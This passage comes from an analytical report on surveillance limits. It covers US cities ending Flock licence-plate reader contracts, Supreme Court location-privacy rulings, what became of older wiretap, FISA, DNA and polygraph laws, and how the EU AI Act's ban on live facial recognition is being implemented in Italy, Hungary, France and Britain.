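The face recognition bans of 2019 to 2021 came almost entirely from heavily Democratic places. Opposition to license plate readers has spread much further across the political spectrum. Gioino (2026), in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*, reported in August that two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, had ended their Flock contracts on the same day. Flock's critics in the US Senate ranged from Bernie Sanders on the left to Josh Hawley on the right. Sheriffs in rural Idaho and Virginia also gave up the cameras.

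The two sides often object to different users of the same data. In Providence, residents worried about reports that federal immigration authorities had used Flock's database. DeSantis warned of a "digital AI surveillance state" that follows drivers wherever they go. In Palm Bay, Florida, and Neenah, Wisconsin, opponents cited the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. A councillor can vote to remove a camera for any of these reasons without accepting the others.

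Plate readers also record every driver who passes, including people who never expected the police to be interested in them, so opponents could tell almost any audience that the police had records of where its members had driven. Campaigners against facial recognition, by contrast, often had to ask a White majority to worry about errors that fell mostly on Black people.

Elections may have helped, because most American sheriffs are elected and can end a contract without a council vote. The sheriff of Clark County, Wisconsin, said he had cut ties with Flock because he took residents' privacy concerns seriously.

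This agreement is narrower than it seems. A conservative who dislikes government tracking and a progressive who fears deportations can both vote against renewal, but they might disagree over a law defining when police may search the data. The statewide measures in Florida and Texas came from a transport department and a governor, not from legislatures.

### Milwaukee and facial recognition

The backlash has produced fewer new limits on facial recognition itself. The most important is still the Milwaukee police chief's February 2026 ban. Blake found it in effect in September, and no later change is known.

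Asheville, North Carolina, ended its Flock contract, but other local governments' cameras still operate within the city. Milwaukee's ban goes further because it bars detectives from using facial recognition at all, even through a neighbouring department. But the police chief or a successor can withdraw the ban without asking the council.

Opponents of facial recognition also have fewer chances to force a decision. Milwaukee's campaigners had a proposed contract to oppose, but many police departments get free searches from a state or county agency, so they have no contract up for renewal. Federal agents have continued to scan faces in the street, which no city council can forbid.

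### Has anything really changed?

Sceptics argue that cities are keeping the surveillance even as they drop Flock. Centers (2026) makes this case in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*, published in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, and points out that Flock has competitors. Denver ended its Flock contract after a year-long campaign and then signed one with Axon, the body camera maker, on March 31, according to Liberation News, a socialist paper that opposes the cameras. Fresno, California, also replaced Flock with Axon in December, despite an outcry from residents (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*).

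But switching does not explain the total, because the Institute for Justice leaves out places that changed supplier. Several councils also turned down a replacement:

- Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its readers and said it would not hire another company.
- Englewood, Colorado, rejected a proposal to replace Flock's cameras with Axon's.
- Albany, California, refused a smaller system from Motorola three days before its Flock contract ended, as Aleksey (2026), in *Flock is out*, reported.

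Other cities kept the cameras and tightened the rules. San Jose's council voted unanimously in March to scale back parts of its programme (KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026)). Oklahoma City renewed its contract in August despite widespread opposition, but imposed oversight on Flock for the first time, according to Smothers's *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* (2026). San Francisco kept its licence-plate readers in September but restricted their use.

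These decisions disappoint campaigners who want the cameras removed, but they match the National Policing Institute's poll, in which more people wanted new restrictions than removal. They are also evidence against the normalization thesis, because San Jose and San Francisco added limits to a technology their police already used every day.

A stronger objection is that ending a contract is much easier than passing a law. EFF argues that companies had long benefited because councils approved cameras without debate, in bundles of routine items. Once residents started watching for renewal dates, the purchasing process worked in their favour. EFF credits the successful campaigns of 2025 to a committed council member, organized residents who refused to discuss "better policy", and expert help when the decision was being made.

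End dates hurt the bans in California and Baltimore, but end dates in camera contracts help opponents of the cameras, unless the contracts renew automatically. Cohasset, Massachusetts, had to vote to end its contract before it renewed on September 29.

A programme that is easy to cancel may also be easy to restart. In Arvada, Colorado, the police chief ended the programme with an announcement, and unless the council has since passed a rule, a later chief might restart it the same way. Only a prohibition would force the police to argue for the technology in public before bringing it back. New Bedford has one, and El Lago, Texas, was drafting one in October.

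How a ban defines the technology matters as much for plate readers as for face recognition. The Providence ordinance would cover any camera, software or database that automatically collects or searches plate information for police purposes, whoever makes it, but exempts systems used only for tolls, parking or traffic enforcement (Ahlquist (2026), in *Providence residents debate ALPRs at Council meeting*). A ban that named only Flock would still allow Axon and Motorola to bid for contracts.

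Cancelling a contract does not always stop the cameras. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some police departments have had to unplug or remove the cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down. In Eugene, Oregon, police learned from a resident that Flock had reactivated a camera they had ordered it to shut off.

### Were people used to the cameras?

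The revolt against cameras already used in 5,000 communities shows that wide deployment alone doesn't make surveillance politically safe. It is weaker evidence about whether people get used to surveillance, because many may have seen the cameras without knowing what they did. An official in Eastpointe, Michigan, said he was "horrified" by what he learned when he looked into the system, and his council then voted 4 to 1 to end it. People can get used to seeing a camera and still object when they learn that police a thousand miles away can search its records.

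The anger may also be temporary, if news of abuse only briefly made people notice the cameras again. That will become clear only when police ask for the cameras back after the scandals are no longer in the news.

Public opposition has now defeated streetlight cameras twice in San Diego, but the first victory did not stop a later council from approving them again. About a decade ago, the city agreed to spend $30 million on the cameras, which officials promoted as a way to tell residents about traffic, until public opposition ended the project (PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026)). In 2024 the city approved a new contract for streetlight cameras with plate readers attached. The November 2026 vote also turned off 500 of those cameras, according to KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026).

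## What happened to older limits as the technology they covered spread?

Some legal limits have held or grown stronger as the technology they cover became common. As nearly everyone came to carry a phone, the Supreme Court extended constitutional protection to phone location records, most recently in June 2026. The federal laws on wiretaps and workplace lie detector tests have kept their main prohibitions, but lawmakers have greatly loosened the limits on foreign intelligence surveillance and police DNA databases.

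### Why privacy rights might be circular

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search. The amendment does not apply if what they did was not a "search", which courts once decided mainly by asking whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), federal agents had recorded a man's calls with a device on the outside of a public phone booth. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though nobody had entered the booth.

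Justice John Marshall Harlan II proposed the test that courts now use. Police conduct a search if they intrude on an expectation of privacy that a person actually has and that society is prepared to recognize as reasonable.

The "reasonable expectation of privacy" test could be circular. Suppose a city installs cameras that recognize faces, and after ten years every resident assumes that the police know where they go. A court might then find that nobody reasonably expects privacy on the street, so the police need no warrant and could install more cameras. In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, Kugler and Strahilevitz found that judges and scholars of almost every political leaning shared this worry. If the worry is right, a government can avoid the Fourth Amendment's limits by expanding surveillance gradually and telling everyone about it.

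In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on national television that officers could now enter any home without a warrant. If people then stopped expecting privacy at home, the Court wrote, judges should ask what privacy people ought to have. This approach keeps legal protection from shrinking just because expectations do, but it leaves judges to decide how much privacy is enough.

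### When a device is in "general public use"

*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) came closest to making protection depend on how common a technology is. Federal agents had aimed a thermal imager at a house from the street to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. Writing for a five-justice majority, Justice Antonin Scalia held that this was a search. The Court's summary, reproduced in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, limits the rule to technology that reveals what police could otherwise have learned only by entering the home, "at least where" the technology is "not in general public use".

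This wording suggests that police might not need a warrant once enough people own thermal imagers. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent that the threat to privacy would probably grow as such equipment became easier to get, just when the majority's rule might stop applying. Anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone. But the Supreme Court has never used the phrase to withdraw protection from a home, and the majority also warned against letting police technology erode privacy.

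### Phone location records

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court treated the spread of a technology as a reason for more protection. The FBI had obtained records of the cell towers that a robbery suspect's phone had connected to, and prosecutors used them to show that the phone was near four of the robberies, according to the ruling on FindLaw. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional protection for information they share with a business, such as a bank.

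The Court voted 5 to 4 not to apply that doctrine. It reasoned that people could hardly take part in modern life without a phone, so they had not really chosen to give the phone company a record of their movements. The decision covered seven or more days of records and did not decide the question for shorter periods.

The U.S. Supreme Court closed that gap in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the latest ruling on location data. After a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia, police got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres. Officers narrowed the list to nine users, whose movements they could follow over two hours, and then obtained the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

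Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion described Google's records as far more revealing than those in *Carpenter*. Google's records logged a phone's location about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could show which floor of a building it was on. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) contrasts the few hours of data in this case with the days or months covered by *Carpenter*.

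The police had quickly made geofence warrants routine. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Court extended protection anyway, which counts against the idea that protection shrinks as police come to rely on a technique.

The Court also declined to make the right depend on how many people use a service. The government had argued that only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on location history, so those who did had made a free choice. Its lawyer conceded that the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent had turned it on. Kagan asked whether users would lose their rights if a popular feature became less popular. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that police would now need a warrant "regardless of how widespread a technology is".

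Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wanted to abandon the *Katz* test. He wrote that nobody knows whether it depends on the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they should expect. He would have asked whether the data belonged to Chatrie, who could edit, export and delete it. Under that approach, getting used to surveillance would not reduce a person's rights, but those rights might depend on a company's terms of service.

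The *Chatrie* ruling may have little effect on the defendant. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and he could lose even if it was invalid, because courts may admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith. The ruling will also rarely matter for Google's location history. In July 2025 the company began storing those records on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them, so this change did more to stop the practice than the ruling could.

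Neither decision settles whether police need a warrant to recognize faces in public. In *Carpenter*, the Court expressly did not restrict conventional security cameras, and it distinguished *Chatrie* from an older case in which police had followed a car on public roads. A defendant could still argue that searching months of stored footage for one face resembles searching months of phone records, since both let police reconstruct movements they had no reason to follow at the time.

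### Do people's expectations follow the law?

The circularity argument assumes that people change what they expect when the law changes. Kugler and Strahilevitz tested this using *Riley v. California*, the June 2014 Supreme Court ruling that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was unanimous, surprising and front-page news, so if court rulings do change people's expectations, this one was likely to.

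They surveyed a new sample of American adults two weeks before the decision, one week after it, and one and two years later. Each person imagined an arrest and said whether the Constitution required a warrant for each of eight phone searches, such as reading the list of recent calls, and eight physical searches.

| When | People surveyed | Phone searches thought to need a warrant | Physical searches thought to need a warrant |
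|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the ruling | 700 | 66% | 48% |
| One week after | 751 | 72% | 50% |
| One year after | 1,399 | 66% | 47% |
| Two years after | 1,294 | 65% | 48% |

The belief that phone searches need a warrant rose by six points, then returned to its earlier level within a year. Only people who said they had heard of the ruling, about 40 percent of the second sample, showed a change. They thought 77 percent of the phone searches needed a warrant, compared with 68 percent among everyone else. The ruling didn't increase the privacy people expected from other kinds of electronic surveillance, such as GPS tracking of cars. The figures are averages across the eight searches of each kind.

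At the end of each later survey, the researchers also told people about the ruling and asked again. Among those who had not already heard of it, the average rose from 67 to 84 percent. If the researchers had used only this method, they would have found strong circularity, although people may simply have been repeating what the survey had just told them.

These results count against the idea that courts can change how much privacy the public expects. They are weaker evidence about normalization, which depends on people living with surveillance. *Riley* also expanded privacy rights, and people might respond differently to losing them. Kugler and Strahilevitz accept that expectations could shift over five or ten years if people notice a new police practice. They doubt this would happen often, because most people never see the police conduct a search. An earlier study found that Americans still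 considered police use of informants and bank records highly intrusive long after courts had approved both.

Another of their results, however, is what the normalization thesis predicts. They asked whether police use of facial recognition at a public sporting event would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average fell from 2.67 in June 2014 to 2.47 in summer 2016. But the fall was small, and few Americans are likely to have encountered the technology at a stadium by then. The average also fell for police secretly switching on a laptop's webcam, which hardly anyone could have got used to. Something other than familiarity may therefore explain both changes, though the surveys do not show what.

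### Wiretaps since 1968

Judges can extend a constitutional right to a new technology, as they did in *Chatrie*, but a statute changes only when enough lawmakers vote to change it. The federal wiretap law of 1968, passed months after *Katz*, made it a crime to intercept phone calls or bug private conversations unless a participant consents or a judge approves. To get approval, investigators must have probable cause to suspect one of a list of crimes and must explain why ordinary methods have failed or would not work. An order lasts up to 30 days. Officers must avoid recording irrelevant conversations, and the people named in the order normally learn about the wiretap afterwards. Victims of illegal wiretapping can sue.

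According to the federal courts' yearly reports, judges authorized 174 wiretaps in 1968, when the law was in force for only half the year, and 4,148 in 2015. By 2023 the number had fallen by about half, probably in part because encryption makes many conversations harder to intercept. Judges refuse almost no applications, which might mean that they approve too readily or that prosecutors bring only strong cases because the paperwork is demanding.

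Congress has lengthened the list of crimes that can justify a wiretap many times. In 1986 it extended the wiretap law to email and other electronic messages, but with weaker protections. Federal prosecutors can seek to intercept these messages when investigating any federal felony, and the statute does not require courts to exclude messages that police intercepted illegally. Since 1994 phone companies have had to build their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps. Police can also meet a much lower legal standard to get a list of the numbers someone dials.

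The main rule has nevertheless lasted for more than half a century. Police still need a judge's order to secretly listen to a call, even though they now do so far more often. The rise in wiretaps does not by itself show that the limit failed, because the law was meant to control wiretapping, not end it.

### Foreign intelligence since 1978

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) followed a Senate investigation that exposed decades of spying on Americans, including Martin Luther King Jr. It required the government to get an order from a secret court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes. The court had to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

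The government bypassed the limit before Congress changed it. Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without orders from the FISA court. Within seven weeks of the attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which let the government use FISA when foreign intelligence was only "a significant purpose" of an investigation. This made it easier to use intelligence powers in criminal cases. The *New York Times* revealed the NSA programme in December 2005.

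In 2008 Congress authorized much of the surveillance by law. Under Section 702 of FISA, the government can collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The court approves the general procedures once a year. Intelligence agencies reported about 89,000 targets in 2013 and about 292,000 in 2024. When Americans call or write to these targets, the government can collect those communications too, and the FBI can search for them afterwards.

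Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In the 2024 debate, the House split 212 to 212 on an amendment that would have required a warrant before agents search the collected messages for an American's communications. A tie defeats an amendment, so the warrant rule failed.

Lawmakers have also taken some powers back. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed that the government was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015. The Patriot Act provision behind it had a sunset clause, and it lapsed in March 2020 because Congress did not renew it. Sunset clauses also helped to end bans on facial recognition in California and Baltimore.

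The 1978 rule still protects people inside the United States whom the government wants to target directly. On the scale used for the city bans, it rates as narrowed by carve-out today and as bypassed from 2001 until 2007, when the government put the secret programme under the court's authority.

### Police DNA databases

Early DNA database laws limited whose DNA police could collect. Virginia began in 1989 with people convicted of sexual and violent crimes and extended its law to everyone convicted of a felony the following year. In 2000 Congress authorized collection from people convicted of certain federal crimes, mostly violent ones. It added all federal felonies in 2004, and a law signed in January 2006 allowed federal agencies to take DNA from people they had only arrested or detained.

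By 2013, 28 states and the federal government had laws on collecting DNA from arrestees. That year the Supreme Court upheld Maryland's law by 5 votes to 4 in *Maryland v. King*. Police had arrested Alonzo King for assault, swabbed his cheek and matched his DNA to an unsolved rape from six years earlier. The majority compared the swab to fingerprinting and photographing, which police already did at every booking, so a familiar practice helped justify a new one. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that police used DNA to solve old crimes, not to confirm who an arrested person was.

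The national DNA database now holds more than 20 million profiles of offenders and arrestees. Since 2020 the government has also collected DNA from many people in immigration detention, most of whom it has not charged with a crime.

The rules that remain mostly govern use. Laboratories store a profile of selected genetic markers rather than a full genome, officials can face penalties for misusing samples, and many people can have their profiles removed if prosecutors drop the case. These rules have legal weight. In his *Chatrie* dissent at the U.S. Supreme Court, Alito cited *King* as a case in which collection was constitutional partly because a state law controlled how officials used the records. But much of the country has dropped the original limit, which allowed police to collect DNA only from people convicted of serious crimes.

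### Lie detectors at work

According to estimates given to Congress, private employers ran about two million lie detector tests a year before 1988, many of them on job applicants. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act banned most of these tests. It exempts government employers, some security and pharmaceutical companies, and investigations of a theft or similar loss in which an employer reasonably suspects a particular worker. Even in such an investigation, the worker can refuse the test. Employees and applicants can sue, and the government can fine employers.

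Congress has barely changed the law since. Routine testing by private employers largely disappeared, although some switched to written honesty tests, which the act does not cover. The government's exemption has mattered more over time, because agencies such as the FBI and CIA still test applicants.

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act defines a lie detector broadly enough to include voice stress analyzers and similar devices. In 2023, a job applicant sued CVS under Massachusetts's own lie detector law over software that analyzed his face and voice in a video interview, and a federal judge let the case go forward in 2024. A definition based on what a device is for can therefore cover technology that lawmakers had never seen.

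Unlike the other three cases, this one offers little evidence of what happens when use spreads, because the ban made the practice rarer. Employers who stopped testing did not build large testing programmes that they would want to defend. The same could happen with facial recognition in a city that bans it before its police depend on it.

### What separates the lasting limits from the eroded ones?

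| Limit | Does a judge approve each target? | Organized defenders | Security crisis | Gain to police or agencies from loosening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps | Yes | Defense lawyers, civil liberties groups | 2001 | Large |
| Foreign intelligence | Not for foreigners abroad since 2008 | Weak until the 2013 leaks | 2001 | Large |
| Police DNA databases | No | Few with political influence | Not the main cause | Large |
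| Lie detectors at work | No | Labor unions, civil liberties groups | None | Little |

A warrant rule helps, but FISA shows that it is not enough. Both the wiretap law and FISA required a judge's approval, and the government wanted more surveillance under both after September 11. One difference is that criminal wiretaps normally become public because prosecutors use the recordings in open court, where a defense lawyer can try to have illegal ones excluded. Most targets of intelligence surveillance never learn of it, so they cannot object. The wiretap rule also rests on the Constitution, so Congress could not abolish it by repealing the statute. Bans on facial recognition have no such support unless courts extend *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* to faces.

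The limits on DNA databases weren't backed by a warrant rule, and no powerful group defended them. People who have been arrested are a scattered group with little political influence, whereas unions represented many of the workers who faced lie detector tests. Police also had much more to gain from larger databases than employers had to lose from limits on lie detector tests, which many scientists considered unreliable. Every profile added to a DNA database may solve an old case, and legislators can point to victims whose attackers the police would otherwise have missed.

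Accuracy may therefore matter as much as the other factors. The lie detector never became reliable enough to weaken the arguments against it, while DNA matching was already accurate when the databases began to grow. Facial recognition is becoming more accurate and helps police solve crimes, so it resembles DNA matching more than the lie detector.

Public familiarity explains little of this history. The Patriot Act passed too soon after the September 11 attacks for people to have grown used to new surveillance. DNA databases fit the normalization thesis better, because they grew in small steps over more than 15 years and each step made the next look modest. But it was lawmakers and judges who treated DNA collection as routine, and the laws do not show whether the public did too.

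Four cases are too few to separate four or five causes, and these four are not a random sample. Leaks and court battles made the dramatic failures famous, while employers' routine compliance with the lie detector law goes unreported. A list drawn from well-known cases therefore probably exaggerates how often limits fail. Adding two less famous laws would change the balance. A 1986 law still bars the federal government from creating a general registry of gun owners, although computers have made one far easier to build, and gun owners' groups defend it fiercely. A 1988 law still restricts what video companies can disclose about what their customers watch, although Congress has made it easier for customers to consent. A fairer test would list every federal limit on surveillance from one period, such as 1968 to 1988, before checking what happened to them.

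## Are Europe's limits on live facial recognition holding?

The European Union's prohibition on live facial recognition by police is holding so far, but it has rarely been tested. It has applied since February 2025, and lawmakers did not change it when they postponed other parts of the law in July 2026. Italy now has a law that uses the exceptions to the prohibition, but police are not known to have used the technology under it. The EU's limit on retrospective searches is weaker, and police do not have to follow it until December 2027. Britain, now outside the EU, has set no such limits in statute, and its police scan millions of faces a year.

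### What the AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans law enforcement from using live facial recognition, or any other real-time remote biometric identification, in places open to the public. Stations, shops and stadiums count as public even if they are privately owned or require a ticket, but border checkpoints do not. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by holding footage back for a few minutes.

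The European Parliament had wanted a prohibition without exceptions. It voted for one in June 2023 and gave it up in a three-day negotiation that December, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. National governments had pressed for police exceptions, and Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* describes Parliament considering them in return for concessions elsewhere in the law. The final text has three groups of exceptions:

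- Police may search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people.
- They may act to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable.
- They may locate or identify a person suspected of one of 16 listed kinds of crime, if the country's maximum sentence for it is at least four years. The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery, but also drug trafficking and environmental crime.

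These exceptions take effect in a member state only if it passes a law allowing some or all of them. It must send that law to the European Commission, the EU's executive, within 30 days of passing it. The law can be stricter than the Act but not looser. If a parliament does nothing, police in that country may not use live facial recognition at all. Vermont's prohibition is similar, since police there also have to wait for lawmakers to authorize them. Ireland and Denmark are exempt from most of these rules because they have opt-outs from EU policing law.

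### A missing child at a station

Suppose a child disappears from a railway station whose cameras can run live facial recognition. Before the police can use it to find her, national law must allow live searches for missing people. Without such a law, they can watch the screens themselves or search the recordings afterwards, but they may not scan passengers' faces live.

If the law exists, the force must already have assessed how its system would affect people's fundamental rights and registered the system in an EU database. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* lets police register late in an emergency but makes no such exception for the assessment, so a force that has done no preparation cannot lawfully start that afternoon.

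Officers then ask a judge, or an independent authority whose decision binds them, for permission. They must show that the search is necessary and proportionate, and the permission must limit the place, the time and the people sought. A judge might let them look for this girl in this station until midnight. If waiting would endanger her, officers can start at once and apply within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and any results.

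The watchlist should hold only the face of the girl the police are looking for. The cameras still scan every passenger, so the search intrudes on everyone in the station. But it should cause far fewer false alerts than a watchlist of thousands, because the software compares each passenger with only one face. If it flags a girl on a platform, officers may not make any decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone. Afterwards, the police must report the use to the national data protection authority and to the authority that supervises AI products.

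If the police believe a man has kidnapped the girl, they can ask to look for him too, because kidnapping is on the list of crimes. They can't add the station's known pickpockets while the system is running, because ordinary theft is not on the list.

### Searches of recorded footage

The Act classes retrospective search as a high-risk use but lets police carry it out if they follow certain rules. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), a legal critique, starts from the difference between live and later identification.

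| | Live facial recognition | Retrospective search for a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Forbidden unless national law uses an exception | Allowed under conditions |
| Crimes covered | 16 listed kinds, with sentences of up to four years or more | Any criminal offence |
| Approval | A judge or an independent authority | A judge, or an authority whose decision a court can review |
| Deadline if police cannot wait | 24 hours | 48 hours |
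| Searches that need no approval | None | A first identification of a suspect, based on facts directly linked to the crime |
| Rule applies from | February 2025 | December 2027 |

The exemption for a first identification covers much of what detectives want from the technology. If an officer has a clear picture of a man stabbing a passenger but doesn't know his name, she can use the software to identify him without asking anyone. She would need approval to use it again later to find out where he went. Police may not use it to search recordings with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a particular missing person.

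Article 5 prohibits three other biometric practices by both companies and public bodies. Nobody may build or expand a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security camera footage. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or bodies, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by traits such as race, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation, although police may label or filter images they hold lawfully.

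### Amendments, reviews and penalties

In 2026 the EU rewrote parts of the Act before many of them had taken effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments dated July 8, was meant to simplify compliance. According to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, an independent guide to the law, the package rolled back nothing already in force and lengthened the list of prohibited practices from eight to ten. One addition, announced in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), covers "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

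The omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including the rule on retrospective searches, by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. Until then, police who search recorded footage must obey older EU data protection law, which lets them process biometric data only when strictly necessary but does not generally require a judge's approval.

The omnibus gave governments their first good opportunity to loosen the prohibition on live facial recognition, and they didn't take it. This is only modest evidence that the prohibition has firm support, because the omnibus was mostly about costs to business.

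Under *Article 112 Evaluation and review*, as published by Springlex, the Commission must also assess once a year whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending, and send its findings to Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. To remove or weaken a prohibition, the Commission would have to propose a new law and get both bodies to pass it. If nobody acts, the prohibition stays in force, whereas a sunset clause would let it expire.

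Nobody is known to have been penalized for breaking the biometric prohibitions. They became enforceable in August 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that regulators had announced no action on any prohibited practice in the first months afterward. It described enforcement power as scattered among many national authorities. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined at all. A software supplier may therefore risk a much larger penalty than a police force does.

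The prohibition has had some effect even without penalties. Czech police had run live facial recognition at Prague's airport since 2018. They switched it off in August 2025, six months after the prohibition began, because no Czech law authorized it under the Act.

### Italy uses the exceptions

On June 10, 2026, Italy's government adopted a first draft of its decree that would have let police use facial recognition both live and on security footage from places and events with special security needs. Padella (2026) argued in *AI Act all'italiana* that the draft claimed to follow the EU's limits while emptying them of substance.

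In July, Italy's data protection authority objected to a part of the draft that would have automatically processed the faces of everyone at a venue. The authority considered this inconsistent with the Act's rule that retrospective searches must be targeted, according to *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), an account by the Italian technology firm noze. The Commission also intervened at the end of the month. "We do not want artificial intelligence to be used to monitor people's daily movements," a spokesperson said (Eunews, 2026).

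The government changed the decree before giving it final approval on August 4. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) reported that the main changes concerned the collection of biometric data in public places. According to noze, cameras at a football match may now record 40,000 fans but may not convert their faces into biometric templates as they arrive. Police can run facial recognition only after they have confirmed an offence, and they must delete the images after seven days unless an investigation is open. Police might identify the same suspect under either version, but under the final one they would not create biometric records of the other fans.

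Italy's rules on live facial recognition took effect on September 30 as part of Legislative Decree 160/2026, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Police need a public prosecutor's permission to use the technology to prevent a crime or an attack. The prosecutor can allow live scanning in a defined area for up to 15 days and can then renew the permission. Police need a judge's permission to use it to investigate a crime.

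Giving this power to prosecutors may be the decree's weakest point in court. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so they arguably meet the Act's requirement for a "judicial authority". But in 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Estonian prosecutor who directed investigations was not independent enough to authorize access to people's phone location records. An Italian arrested after a live scan could argue that the same reasoning applies to facial recognition.

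Il Sole 24 Ore found another possible gap in the text approved in August. One clause seemed to let police keep some images they had collected without the required authorization, but did not make clear in which cases. The EU Act requires police to delete everything if a judge refuses permission, so a broad reading of the Italian clause would conflict with the Act.

A legal power to use real-time facial recognition took effect in Italy on September 30, but there are no known searches under it. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) described the change as a deployment. Italy's experience so far shows how the EU's limit can influence a government that wants to use the exceptions, but not yet how police behave once they can use them.

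Germany may be next. In July 2026 a parliamentary committee approved an overhaul of the 1994 Federal Police Law, with the governing parties in favor and the Greens and the Left opposed. The Munich Eye's *German Federal Police Granted Expanded Surveillance Powers with New Legislation* reported that the bill would allow AI-based real-time surveillance. The headline was premature, because the full parliament still had to vote and is not known to have passed the bill. Sweden's government has also proposed letting police use live facial recognition. Most member states are not known to have passed a law using the exceptions.

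### Hungary and banned assemblies

Hungary's parliament broadened police use of facial recognition in March 2025 without relying on the Act's exceptions. It let police ban assemblies that broke a law against showing homosexuality to children, which threatened Budapest's annual Pride march. It also let them use facial recognition to identify people who committed petty offences, including attending a banned assembly, which carried a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

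Police banned the march that June, but tens of thousands of people attended anyway. In July the police announced that they would not take action against participants. The law may still have frightened some people, and a smaller crowd in a smaller city might have found the threat harder to ignore.

Whether such searches were lawful depended largely on how quickly police made them. Identifying marchers live would break the Act, because attending a march is not on its list of crimes and no other exception fits. But under the Hungarian system, officers sent still pictures to a state forensic institute, which compared them with official photographs, so the government could call the search retrospective. Campaigners argued that the exchange might be fast enough to count as real-time, and that marchers would feel watched either way.

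The Act's rule on retrospective searches requires a link to a crime, which would make it hard to use facial recognition against people who had only committed a petty offence. That rule has been postponed until December 2027, so until then the Act sets no specific limit on a government that waits until the day after a march to identify the crowd. Data protection law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester on the Moscow metro. But such cases take years, so they give little protection to someone deciding whether to join a march next week.

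### France extends its Olympic trial

For the 2024 Paris Olympics, France passed a law in May 2023 that allowed software to scan security footage for events such as a crowd surge, a fire, a person falling, an abandoned bag or someone entering a closed area. The law expressly forbade facial recognition and any other biometric identification, so the EU's prohibition does not apply to this software.

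The trial was supposed to end on March 31, 2025. Parliament tried to extend it to the end of 2027 by adding a clause to a law on transport security, but France's Constitutional Council struck the clause out in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the rest of that law. Lawmakers then put the extension into a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

They did so even though an official evaluation had found the software fairly good at spotting people in forbidden areas but unreliable at noticing fires and abandoned objects. The government could present the poor results as a reason to test the software for longer, and it could have used good results to argue for making the trial permanent.

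Unlike California and Baltimore, which had put end dates on bans, France put one on a permission. That should have helped opponents of the cameras, but the government wanted the extension and had a majority for it, so the end date only forced a new debate. The trial's ban on facial recognition has survived, which counts against the fear that each step in surveillance leads quickly to the next. Still, cameras with this software would be easier to adapt if France later allowed live identification.

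### Britain deployed first

Police in London and South Wales began using live facial recognition in 2016 and 2017 without a statute written for it. They relied on their general duty to prevent and detect crime, and on data protection, equality and human rights law. Officers usually park a van on a busy street, put up signs and compare passers-by with a watchlist that may hold thousands of faces.

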